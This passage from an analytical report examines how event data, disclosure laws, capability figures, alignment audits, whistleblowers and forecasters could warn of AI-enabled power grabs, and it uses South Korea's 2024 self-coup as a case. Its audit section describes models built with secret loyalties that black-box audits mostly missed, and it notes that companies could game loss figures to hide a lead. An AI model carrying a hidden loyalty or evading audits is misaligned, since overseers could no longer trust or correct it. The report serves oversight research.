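| 2 to 20 | 28.1 | Under a month | Under a month |

The simple formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, and it is too pessimistic at the false-alarm rates used here. The figures in parentheses come from a more accurate approximation for CUSUM, a standard procedure that adds up the evidence month by month and resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative.

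All these figures assume that the counts vary only by chance, that each month is independent of the last, that the analyst knows both averages in advance, that the rise happens all at once and persists, and that each event enters the data exactly once. Real data violate all of these assumptions. For example, protests set off other protests, news coverage grows and shrinks, and erosion usually builds up slowly. The delays in parentheses are therefore closer to a best case than to what a working system would achieve.

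Checking the data daily instead of monthly hardly helps to detect small changes, because events still occur at the same rate. It only removes the wait for the end of the month. Independent evidence helps more. If two independent kinds of event both rose from 2 to 3 a month, their *D* values would add up and the delay would be about half as long. But counts taken from the same newspapers are rarely independent.

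These delays remove much of the advantage of event data over annual indices. If some type of event in the United States had risen from 2 to 3 a month when President Trump took office in January 2025, a monitor set to allow one false alarm per decade would have raised an alarm between about December 2025 and November 2026. V-Dem reported the fall in US scores in March 2026. For a change as large as the one in the last row of the table, the alarm would have come more than a year before V-Dem's report.

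### Six hours in Seoul

Event data should catch a self-coup quickly because it is a large, sudden change, but South Korea's self-coup shows that fast detection can be of little use. President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative elected in 2022, faced an opposition-controlled National Assembly that had blocked the budget and repeatedly moved to impeach officials. The constitution allows a majority of the Assembly to end martial law. The table gives the main steps in local time. Investigators, prosecutors and witnesses revealed most of the hidden steps afterward.

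| When | What happened | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Yoon tells the defense minister and the intelligence chief over dinner that he means to declare martial law soon, and both object | No |
| September 2024 | Opposition politicians say that the government is preparing martial law, and the president's office calls the claim groundless | Yes |
| December 3, 5:00 p.m. | Special forces units receive orders to prepare for an operation | No |
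| 7:00 p.m. | Yoon meets two police chiefs, who receive a list of about ten people to arrest | No |
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on live television | Yes |
| 10:48 p.m. | The military first asks for permission to fly helicopters through Seoul's restricted airspace | No |
| 11:04 p.m. | Police have closed every entrance to the Assembly | Yes |
| 11:25 p.m. | The martial law commander bans political activity and puts the media under military control | Yes |
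| 11:31 p.m. | The command responsible for the airspace approves the flights after refusing several times | No |
| December 4, 12:36 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the Assembly building | Yes |
| 12:48 a.m. | The Assembly opens an emergency session | Yes |
| 1:02 a.m. | All 190 lawmakers present vote to end martial law | Yes |
| 4:27 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will lift it | Yes |

The published risk models were poorly placed to warn of South Korea's self-coup attempt. V-Dem's forecasts ended with 2023, and models trained on Powell and Thyne's list exclude self-coups. South Korea was also rich and had been a democracy since 1987, so a model based on structural indicators would rank it among the safest countries. John Chin and Joe Wright added the attempt to their database of coup attempts only afterward, according to Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*,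 and V-Dem's scores for 2024 came out in March 2025.

Event data could have recorded the opposition's warnings in September, but only as ACCUSE, the PLOVER type for criticism, and accusations were common that autumn. By the time of the declaration, the opposition had brought 22 impeachment motions against members of Yoon's administration, according to Hong in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. A count of records would have shown a bitter political conflict without identifying the accusation that mattered. The first unmistakable record was of the declaration itself, at 10:27 p.m., so it gave no lead time.

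Some people had much more notice than the event data provided. Yoon's then defense minister and his intelligence chief had heard about the idea of martial law eight months before he declared it, and the opposition had talked about it in public for three months. Kim Min-seok, one of the politicians who raised the alarm, had some credibility because he had also warned of martial law plans in 2016. A military document from early 2017 later turned out to contain a detailed plan, which included putting tanks in central Seoul and arresting lawmakers to stop them from voting. Even so, the ruling party's floor leader dismissed the September warning as scare tactics. At his confirmation hearing that month, the incoming defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, called talk of martial law out of date. The Assembly did not bar security forces from entering its building without the Speaker's approval until July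 2025.

### Who stopped it

The Assembly's 2024 vote legally ended martial law, but ending it in practice depended on soldiers, officials and the public treating the vote as binding. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* points out that in 1952 an earlier president ignored the Assembly's resolution to lift martial law. According to prosecutors, Yoon told a commander after the vote to keep going, saying he could declare martial law two or three more times.

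Assembly staff and some soldiers had already slowed the operation down. About 1,900 police officers blocked the Assembly, according to I-CONnect, and lawmakers climbed the walls to get in. Staff piled up furniture and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers. The troops hesitated in front of unarmed citizens, which gave lawmakers time to gather, according to The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*. Some soldiers sent to seize election commission offices stopped at rest areas or ate noodles at a convenience store because they thought their orders were illegal. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who led the special forces, said he had kept live ammunition from individual soldiers and refused an order to drag lawmakers out of the chamber.

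Accounts like these need checking because the people who gave them faced prosecution. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, testified that he had ignored a request to track politicians for arrest, but the Constitutional Court removed him for sending police to keep lawmakers away from the vote, as the Associated Press reported in *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025). A criminal court later sentenced him to 12 years in prison. The evidence for restraint among the troops is stronger. When the same court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026, it cited efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force as one reason not to impose the death penalty, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Both sides appealed.

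The soldiers entered the building only 26 minutes before the vote, after a dispute over airspace had held up their helicopters for 43 minutes. If the flights had gone ahead at the first request and everything else had taken as long, the soldiers would have been inside by about 11:53 p.m., almost an hour before the session opened. This is a guess, since other things might have changed too, but it suggests that a few officers who refused to approve an unexplained flight may have decided the outcome.

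AI could replace many of the people who caused these delays. An automated airspace system that prioritized presidential orders would have approved the helicopters immediately, and autonomous weapons would not have been slowed by soldiers' reluctance to confront a crowd. An AI system searching phone records would not have needed a police chief's cooperation to locate the politicians on the list. The trial court also found that Yoon's plan was not very sophisticated. A leader with exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser might have planned to secure the chamber before the announcement.

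Lawmakers, citizens and judges are harder to replace with AI, but that night they depended on soldiers and police. Lawmakers could vote only because soldiers and police failed to keep them out. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office 111 days after receiving the case, according to Hong. Had his self-coup succeeded, he would already have been in control for months. The groups whose role AI threatens most directly therefore gave the legislature and the court time to act.

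But the effect of automation would depend on the system's instructions. The officers who refused the flights were applying a rule that the military had to state its purpose, and software could apply the same rule regardless of pressure from a general. Many people also obeyed that night, including the officers who closed the gates. A system built to follow the law over the president might have done more to stop him than some of them did. No country has security forces automated to this degree, so both possibilities are inferences from one case.

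### Why people disagree about a warning

South Koreans could respond within hours because soldiers in parliament left little doubt about what was happening. When erosion is gradual, people have much more time to respond but are much less certain that democracy is under threat. Somer and McCoy call this problem regime uncertainty. People who want to defend democracy can't agree whether a government's actions are ordinary policies they dislike or a threat to the system itself.

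Somer and McCoy divide these people by how they respond. Cautioners see some violations but no imminent danger, and favor ordinary opposition through elections, courts and parliament. Alarmists see an imminent danger and favor extraordinary measures, such as government shutdowns, boycotts or general strikes. Strategic alarmists agree with alarmists about the danger but stick mostly to ordinary methods, because they doubt the public would support anything more drastic.

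Turkey's 2010 referendum divided people in this way. The government put 26 constitutional amendments to a single yes-or-no vote. Most strengthened civil liberties or social rights, but a few opened the way to packing the courts. Cautioners judged the amendments one at a time and voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes." Alarmists saw the court amendments as part of a pattern and called for a no vote or a boycott. Some strategic alarmists shared these suspicions but voted yes, hoping that a friendlier government would stay democratic.

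An event-data alarm would not have settled that argument. These voters could all read the amendments but disagreed about what the government intended to do with them. If anyone had collected enough cases, an alarm could have shown that similar packages had often preceded court packing elsewhere, but people urging caution could still have replied that Turkey was different.

In a later example from the United States, the Senate's Democratic leader helped Republicans avoid a government shutdown in March 2025, angering many in his party who wanted to resist the Trump administration. By late January 2026, after immigration officers had killed two American citizens in Minneapolis, Democrats united behind the threat of a partial shutdown. V-Dem did not report the record fall in the country's scores until March 2026, so particular events had already changed minds before the index could have any effect.

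Somer and McCoy argue that learning from other countries to recognize the early signs of backsliding would help people agree sooner, and that agreement may matter even more than choosing the best interpretation. Their cases make this plausible but don't test it. The cases also suggest that an alarm could backfire, because people who believe democracy is already lost may see no point in voting. Venezuela's opposition denounced the 2004 recall referendum as fraudulent and then struggled to get its supporters to vote in local elections later that year. In 2005 it boycotted the legislative elections, which helped Hugo Chávez's party take full control of the legislature.

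### How often erosion stops

Somer and McCoy identify 25 countries that have backslid since 1990. Only four have returned to their original level of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has stayed there for more than five years. In *Democracy in Trouble*, Williamson, Akor and Edgell count 65 episodes since 1900 in which a declining democracy broke down and ten in which it survived, with 17 undecided at the end of 2022. Many of the breakdowns were coups or foreign invasions, which are poor evidence about slow erosion. Without those and other episodes shorter than three years, their figures leave 28 breakdowns and seven survivals, so about one in five survived.

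This makes late warnings look nearly useless, but the numbers don't show that early ones would be. A country enters either dataset only after a substantial fall, at least 0.10 points by the usual rule. If a court or an election stopped erosion after a fall of 0.05, neither dataset would include the case. Both datasets are therefore most likely to miss the cases where early action worked, and nobody knows how many there are.

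### When the government pays for the warning

Someone must also have the job of responding to a warning, and governments can abolish those jobs. In 2025, the United States closed much of its capacity to prevent conflict abroad. In February, the government put the staff of USAID's conflict-prevention bureau on leave. On July 11, the State Department laid off staff at its Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations and its office for countering violent extremism, and both units shut down. All programs under the Global Fragility Act also stopped, according to The African Mirror's *Trump administration cuts to terrorism prevention departments could leave Americans exposed*. President Trump signed that law in 2019 to fund $1.5 billion of prevention work over five years in places such as Libya, Mozambique and coastal West Africa. One of its programs monitored signs of terrorist recruitment.

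Kris Inman, the political scientist who wrote the article, had worked on some of these programs and opposed the cuts. Inman describes the cuts as a loss to counterterrorism and does not suggest that the government wanted to silence warnings about itself. The offices monitored other countries, so their closure isn't evidence of a cover-up at home, but it does show how quickly a government can remove the people who would receive warnings.

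The conflict of interest is worse when the warning is about the government that pays for it. The CIA funds POLECAT, and the 2025 cuts also ended Machine Learning for Peace's forecasts. A president who wanted to avoid an unwelcome warning could let a contract expire rather than falsify data, and it would look like an ordinary budget decision. Foreign funding avoids this problem, but the government can then dismiss the warning as foreign interference.

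Officials who receive warnings can be part of the threat. In South Korea, the military's Defense Counterintelligence Command is supposed to watch for disloyalty in the ranks. In November 2024 its commander had it prepare documents for martial law, and on the night of the declaration its officers set out to arrest the leaders of the Assembly and of both main parties. An officer who learned of the plot that evening might have reported it to the Command or to the national police chief, but both were helping carry it out. The police chief had received the arrest list more than three hours before the public learned anything.

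## What other records could fill the gaps?

News-based event data miss what insiders know, but the people closest to a power grab leave traces in contracts, company disclosures, audits and complaints to regulators. Forecasters can weigh these records together. Each record's usefulness depends on what it covers, who controls it, how often it is updated and whether anyone has shown that it works.

| Record | What it could show | Who controls it | Updates | Evidence that it works |
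|---|---|---|---|---|
| New event types coded from official documents | Changes in who buys, commands and inspects government AI | Governments publish, outsiders code | Daily to quarterly | None, because nobody has built it |
| Index of AI power | Which groups are gaining influence over others | Researchers | Not running | None |
| Disclosures required by law | Safety plans and serious incidents | Companies write them, regulators receive them | Within days of an incident | Too new to judge |
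| Voluntary capability figures | How far internal models are ahead of public ones | Companies | When they choose | Partial |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Hidden objectives in a model | Companies decide on access | Once per model, at best | Weak without inside access |
| Whistleblowers | Plans and orders | Employees | Any time | Past plots came to light this way |
| Forecasters | Probability of a defined event | Forecasting sites and their users | Daily | Good for ordinary politics, untested here |

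### New event types

PLOVER and the Democratic Erosion Event Dataset have no event types for most AI-specific steps. Researchers could add some and code them from contract notices, court filings and official gazettes, in which governments publish decrees and appointments. The five types sketched below adapt rules that Davidson and colleagues propose for governments, such as buying military AI from several suppliers and never letting one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

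| Type | Record it when | Do not record | Extra fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUY | A government body signs, renews or cancels a contract for AI used in war, policing, surveillance, taxation, courts or elections | Office software, or research with no planned use | Supplier, underlying model, other suppliers for the same task |
| REPLACE | An official document gives an AI system a decision that an official used to make | Tools that draft or advise while an official still decides | Posts before and after, whether a person can still refuse |
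| COMMAND | An order changes who can instruct or stop an AI system used by soldiers, police or spies | A renamed unit with the same people in charge | Number of people who must agree, before and after |
| LIMIT | A party adds, removes or formally demands the removal of a restriction on government use of an AI system | General statements of principle | The restriction, and whether the other side accepted |
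| INSPECT | A court, legislature or auditor gains, loses or fails to get access to a government AI system or its records | Routine published reports | Who asked, and what the government withheld |

Coders would also give each record a direction: +1 if control moved into fewer hands, −1 if it moved into more, 0 if nothing changed and "unknown" if the document doesn't make this clear. They need to record moves both ways because otherwise the count would rise in any country that used more AI, whatever its leaders were doing.

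These rules record that the office of Norland's president gained sole control over police patrols, a detail that PLOVER loses. That handover would be a COMMAND record with a direction of +1. The Department of War's demand that Anthropic drop two restrictions would be a LIMIT record, marked as refused, and the order to stop using the company's products would be a cancellation under BUY. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would not enter the data until an order took effect, and its direction would be "unknown" unless the order specified who had to approve the use of weapons.

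Albania is a real test case for REPLACE. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would gradually take over decisions on public tenders. A news-based system would record the announcement, but under the rule above, coders would wait for a document that moved a particular decision from officials to the software. They would also note who could change the software's instructions, which matters more than Diella's title.

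The weakness of this approach is that governments write the documents and decide which ones to publish. The US government publishes most defense contract data about 90 days late and does not publish classified contracts. US civilian agencies list their uses of AI in public inventories, but intelligence agencies do not have to. A government that wanted to hide a change in command could classify the order, so a growing share of "unknown" records might be worth investigating.

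A pilot could show whether the new types are usable. Two people would separately code the same few hundred documents, and the researchers would check how often the two agreed. The researchers would then compare the number of +1 records in countries where democracy stayed healthy with the number in other countries. If the healthy democracies had as many, the new types would mostly add false alarms.

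### Measuring concentration

An index could turn many such records into a single trend. The best-developed proposal is *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues. It builds on the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea that power is a relation between two actors, so the index would score pairs instead of giving each actor a total. Its four starting groups are governments, the technology sector, academia and civil society.

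Each ordered pair of groups gets six components. Suppose a company supplies Norland's police software and wants parliament to renew the contract. The company's *bases* are its resources, here the software. Its *means* are how it uses them, such as threatening to withdraw support. The *scope* is the behavior it can affect, here the vote on renewal, and the *degree* is how much it changes the chance of a yes vote, say from 40 to 70 percent. The last two components are the costs to the company of applying pressure and to parliament of complying. Four groups make 12 ordered pairs, so a full index would have at least 72 entries.

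Nobody has computed the index on real data. Kim and colleagues present the framework as the first of ten steps in building an index, and recommend that a panel of experts choose the indicators over several rounds of anonymous surveys. Some components will be hard to measure. For example, nobody can observe the 40 percent chance that Norland's parliament would have renewed the contract without the threat, so experts would have to estimate it. The index would then face the same disputes about expert bias as V-Dem.

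The larger problem for early warning is the choice of groups. If a president takes control of AI systems from the courts and the legislature, power moves within "government", so the score between government and other groups might not change. Kim and colleagues allow for splitting groups, and a version of the score meant to detect power grabs would have to split governments into branches and companies into executives and staff.

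The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use, is a simpler measure available now. It adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Four equal shares give an index of 4 × 25², or 2,500. Without Anthropic, three equal shares would give 3,333. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US merger guidelines treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The Pentagon figures use contract ceilings, not actual spending, and cover only one group of contracts.

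Analysts would also have to identify which AI model each supplier uses. Davidson and colleagues warn that several military contractors could depend on one AI developer. If four contractors with equal shares used the same underlying model, the index would be 2,500 when calculated by contractor but 10,000 when calculated by model. The BUY type therefore has a separate field for the model.

### What the law makes developers disclose

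Contracts contain no information about a model that a company keeps for itself, so disclosure laws are the next source to check. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and an Illinois law starts the same year, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. These summaries are confidential, so an early-warning system outside the state government could not use them.

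*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check those disclosures. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, makes a similar case for disclosure. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

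For power grabs, though, these laws have two large gaps. The first is their definition of harm. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm must also result from one of a few causes, such as expert help with a chemical or nuclear weapon, a crime that an AI system commits with no meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. California's definition is very similar. Seizing power is not on the list. An AI system that did exactly what a chief executive told it to would be under human control, so the clauses about oversight and escape would probably not apply.

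The other gap comes from the threshold, since both states' laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than this in a single training run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. California counts later fine-tuning toward the total, which may bring some of these models back in. Even so, the laws may miss some of the most capable models in use, which they were meant to cover.

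The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Developers of such models must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026. But these duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market. The act's preamble excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights.

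Reports that regulators do receive may not reach anyone who can act on them. New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours but exempts the reports from its public records law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require companies to report incidents but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence companies must keep. If someone discovered a model's hidden loyalty a year after its training, the logs that could identify who put it there might be gone.

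California may tighten its AI safety rules. In November 2026, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### Capability figures as a measure of exclusive access

An outsider could look for signs of exclusive access by comparing a company's best internal model with its best public one, but companies rarely published the data needed for this until late 2026.

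On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Language models first learn to predict text (pretraining) and then practice tasks with feedback (reinforcement learning). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage, so lower is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step.

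In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to the figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The chart also includes an unreleased internal model.

An outsider can use such a trend to convert a gap in loss into time. Suppose a company's internal model has a loss 0.05 below that of its best public model. That gap equals just under four months of progress at the recent rate, but more than two years at the earlier rate, so the analyst has to keep re-estimating the trend.

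Anthropic replied on December 4 with its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to 机器之心, its charts included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. This is direct public evidence that a leading company's staff can use a considerably better model than its customers can.

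Loss alone is a poor measure of that lead, because it leaves out the second stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5's lower loss would rank it above o3 in capability, but it scored only 137 (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026, a Chinese report on Kaplan's article).

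Kaplan also argues that companies could easily game a limit on loss by training in ways that raise the loss without weakening the model. A company that wanted to hide its lead could do the same, or leave its newest model off the chart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that scores are hard to compare between companies because they use different data and split up text differently. OpenAI tested its models on its own code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

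Broader capability scores avoid some of these problems. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user examined a METR chart that appears to cover Anthropic's models. Two unreleased versions were 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of public models from the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the trend of 29 points a year. That would be a small lead, but the user inferred which models were which, because METR could publish almost none of the underlying data.

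None of these figures shows how many people can use an internal model. A company where all staff use the model would publish the same curve as one where only the chief executive does. Davidson and colleagues want companies to disclose who is using the most capable systems, for what, and with how much computing power. They accept that some of this can't be public, and want companies to share that part with a significant number of their own employees, expert bodies, officials, and legislators from every major party. Including opposition legislators matters because officials who receive a warning may be in on the plot, as in South Korea.

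### Audits and whistleblowers

Alignment audits investigate whether a model has hidden objectives, such as a secret loyalty, which would not appear in a capability score. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to see a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. The methods are still immature. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that when researchers built narrow loyalties into small models, audits that could only question the models mostly missed them, while checks of the training data did better.

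A monitor should record how much access the auditors had as well as what they concluded, because a shallow audit and a deep one could lead to the same press release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 percent chance of having a secret loyalty. A clean result from a shallow audit that would catch 5 percent of such loyalties lowers that chance only to 0.95 percent, while a clean result from a deep audit that would catch 90 percent lowers it to 0.1 percent.

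Companies could also publish a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters the model. Davidson and colleagues recommend taking one right after training and storing it in several safe places. A later mismatch would be a dated, checkable event, the kind that event data record well. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that someone had built into the model during training.

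Employees may notice problems that audits miss, but SB 53's whistleblower protections cover staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer outside the safety team might have to rely on general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking. Davidson and colleagues note that inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal, so an engineer who reported one might have no clear protection.

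Automation would also leave fewer employees to blow the whistle. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems themselves alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. But if a system handled 100 million conversations a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, investigators would get 100 false alerts a day from novelists, students and people playing games. Alerts would be more practical inside a government or an AI company, where there are fewer users. Whoever controlled the system could still turn the alerts off, so an outside party would need to check that they were working.

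### Forecasters

Human forecasters can consider contracts, disclosures and rumors together, and can estimate the chance of something that has never happened. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, tested whether machines could help human forecasters in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which began in 2017. In one team's trial, 1,085 people made forecasts on 398 questions over eight months. The team's combined human and machine forecasts were more accurate than those of a comparison group that had no machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters who saw the machine's predictions also beat those who saw only historical data. Machines help most when there is a past series to extrapolate, and no such series exists for AI-enabled power grabs.

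Language models can now forecast by themselves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing comparison, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) had an average error of 0.081 in October 2025, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. By the institute's trend line, models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. Models have improved a great deal since the comparison, so the 2025 gap is probably out of date. Humans and AI systems also disagree in their Metaculus forecasts of Bright Line Watch's year-end rating, but a single question can't show which group forecasts better.

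Accuracy on ordinary questions says little about rare ones. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 30 stable democracies a 0.1 percent chance of a power grab every year, another gives each 1 percent, and the first is right. The expected difference between their error scores is less than 0.0001, which is tiny next to the 0.02 between the superforecasters and GPT-4.5. A more sensitive test compares how probable each forecaster made the actual outcomes. The average evidence per country-year is

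0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.0067

Odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the better forecaster require a total of ln(20), or about 3. That takes roughly 445 country-years, or 15 years of data from all 30 countries.

Questions about earlier steps would give results much sooner. Metaculus already asks such questions about democratic erosion in the United States. The five event types could be turned into similar questions about AI, such as "By the end of 2027, will any G20 government publish an order that lets one person approve an attack by autonomous weapons?" Enough of these would resolve each year to show who forecasts them well, but not whether the steps lead to a power grab.

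Forecasting sites regularly post questions about coups in particular countries. These are easy to settle because coups are public. Questions about hidden control of AI are much harder to settle. A question about whether a major model had a secret loyalty would resolve as "no" unless someone found one, so forecasters would earn the best scores by predicting whether investigators would find a loyalty rather than whether one existed.
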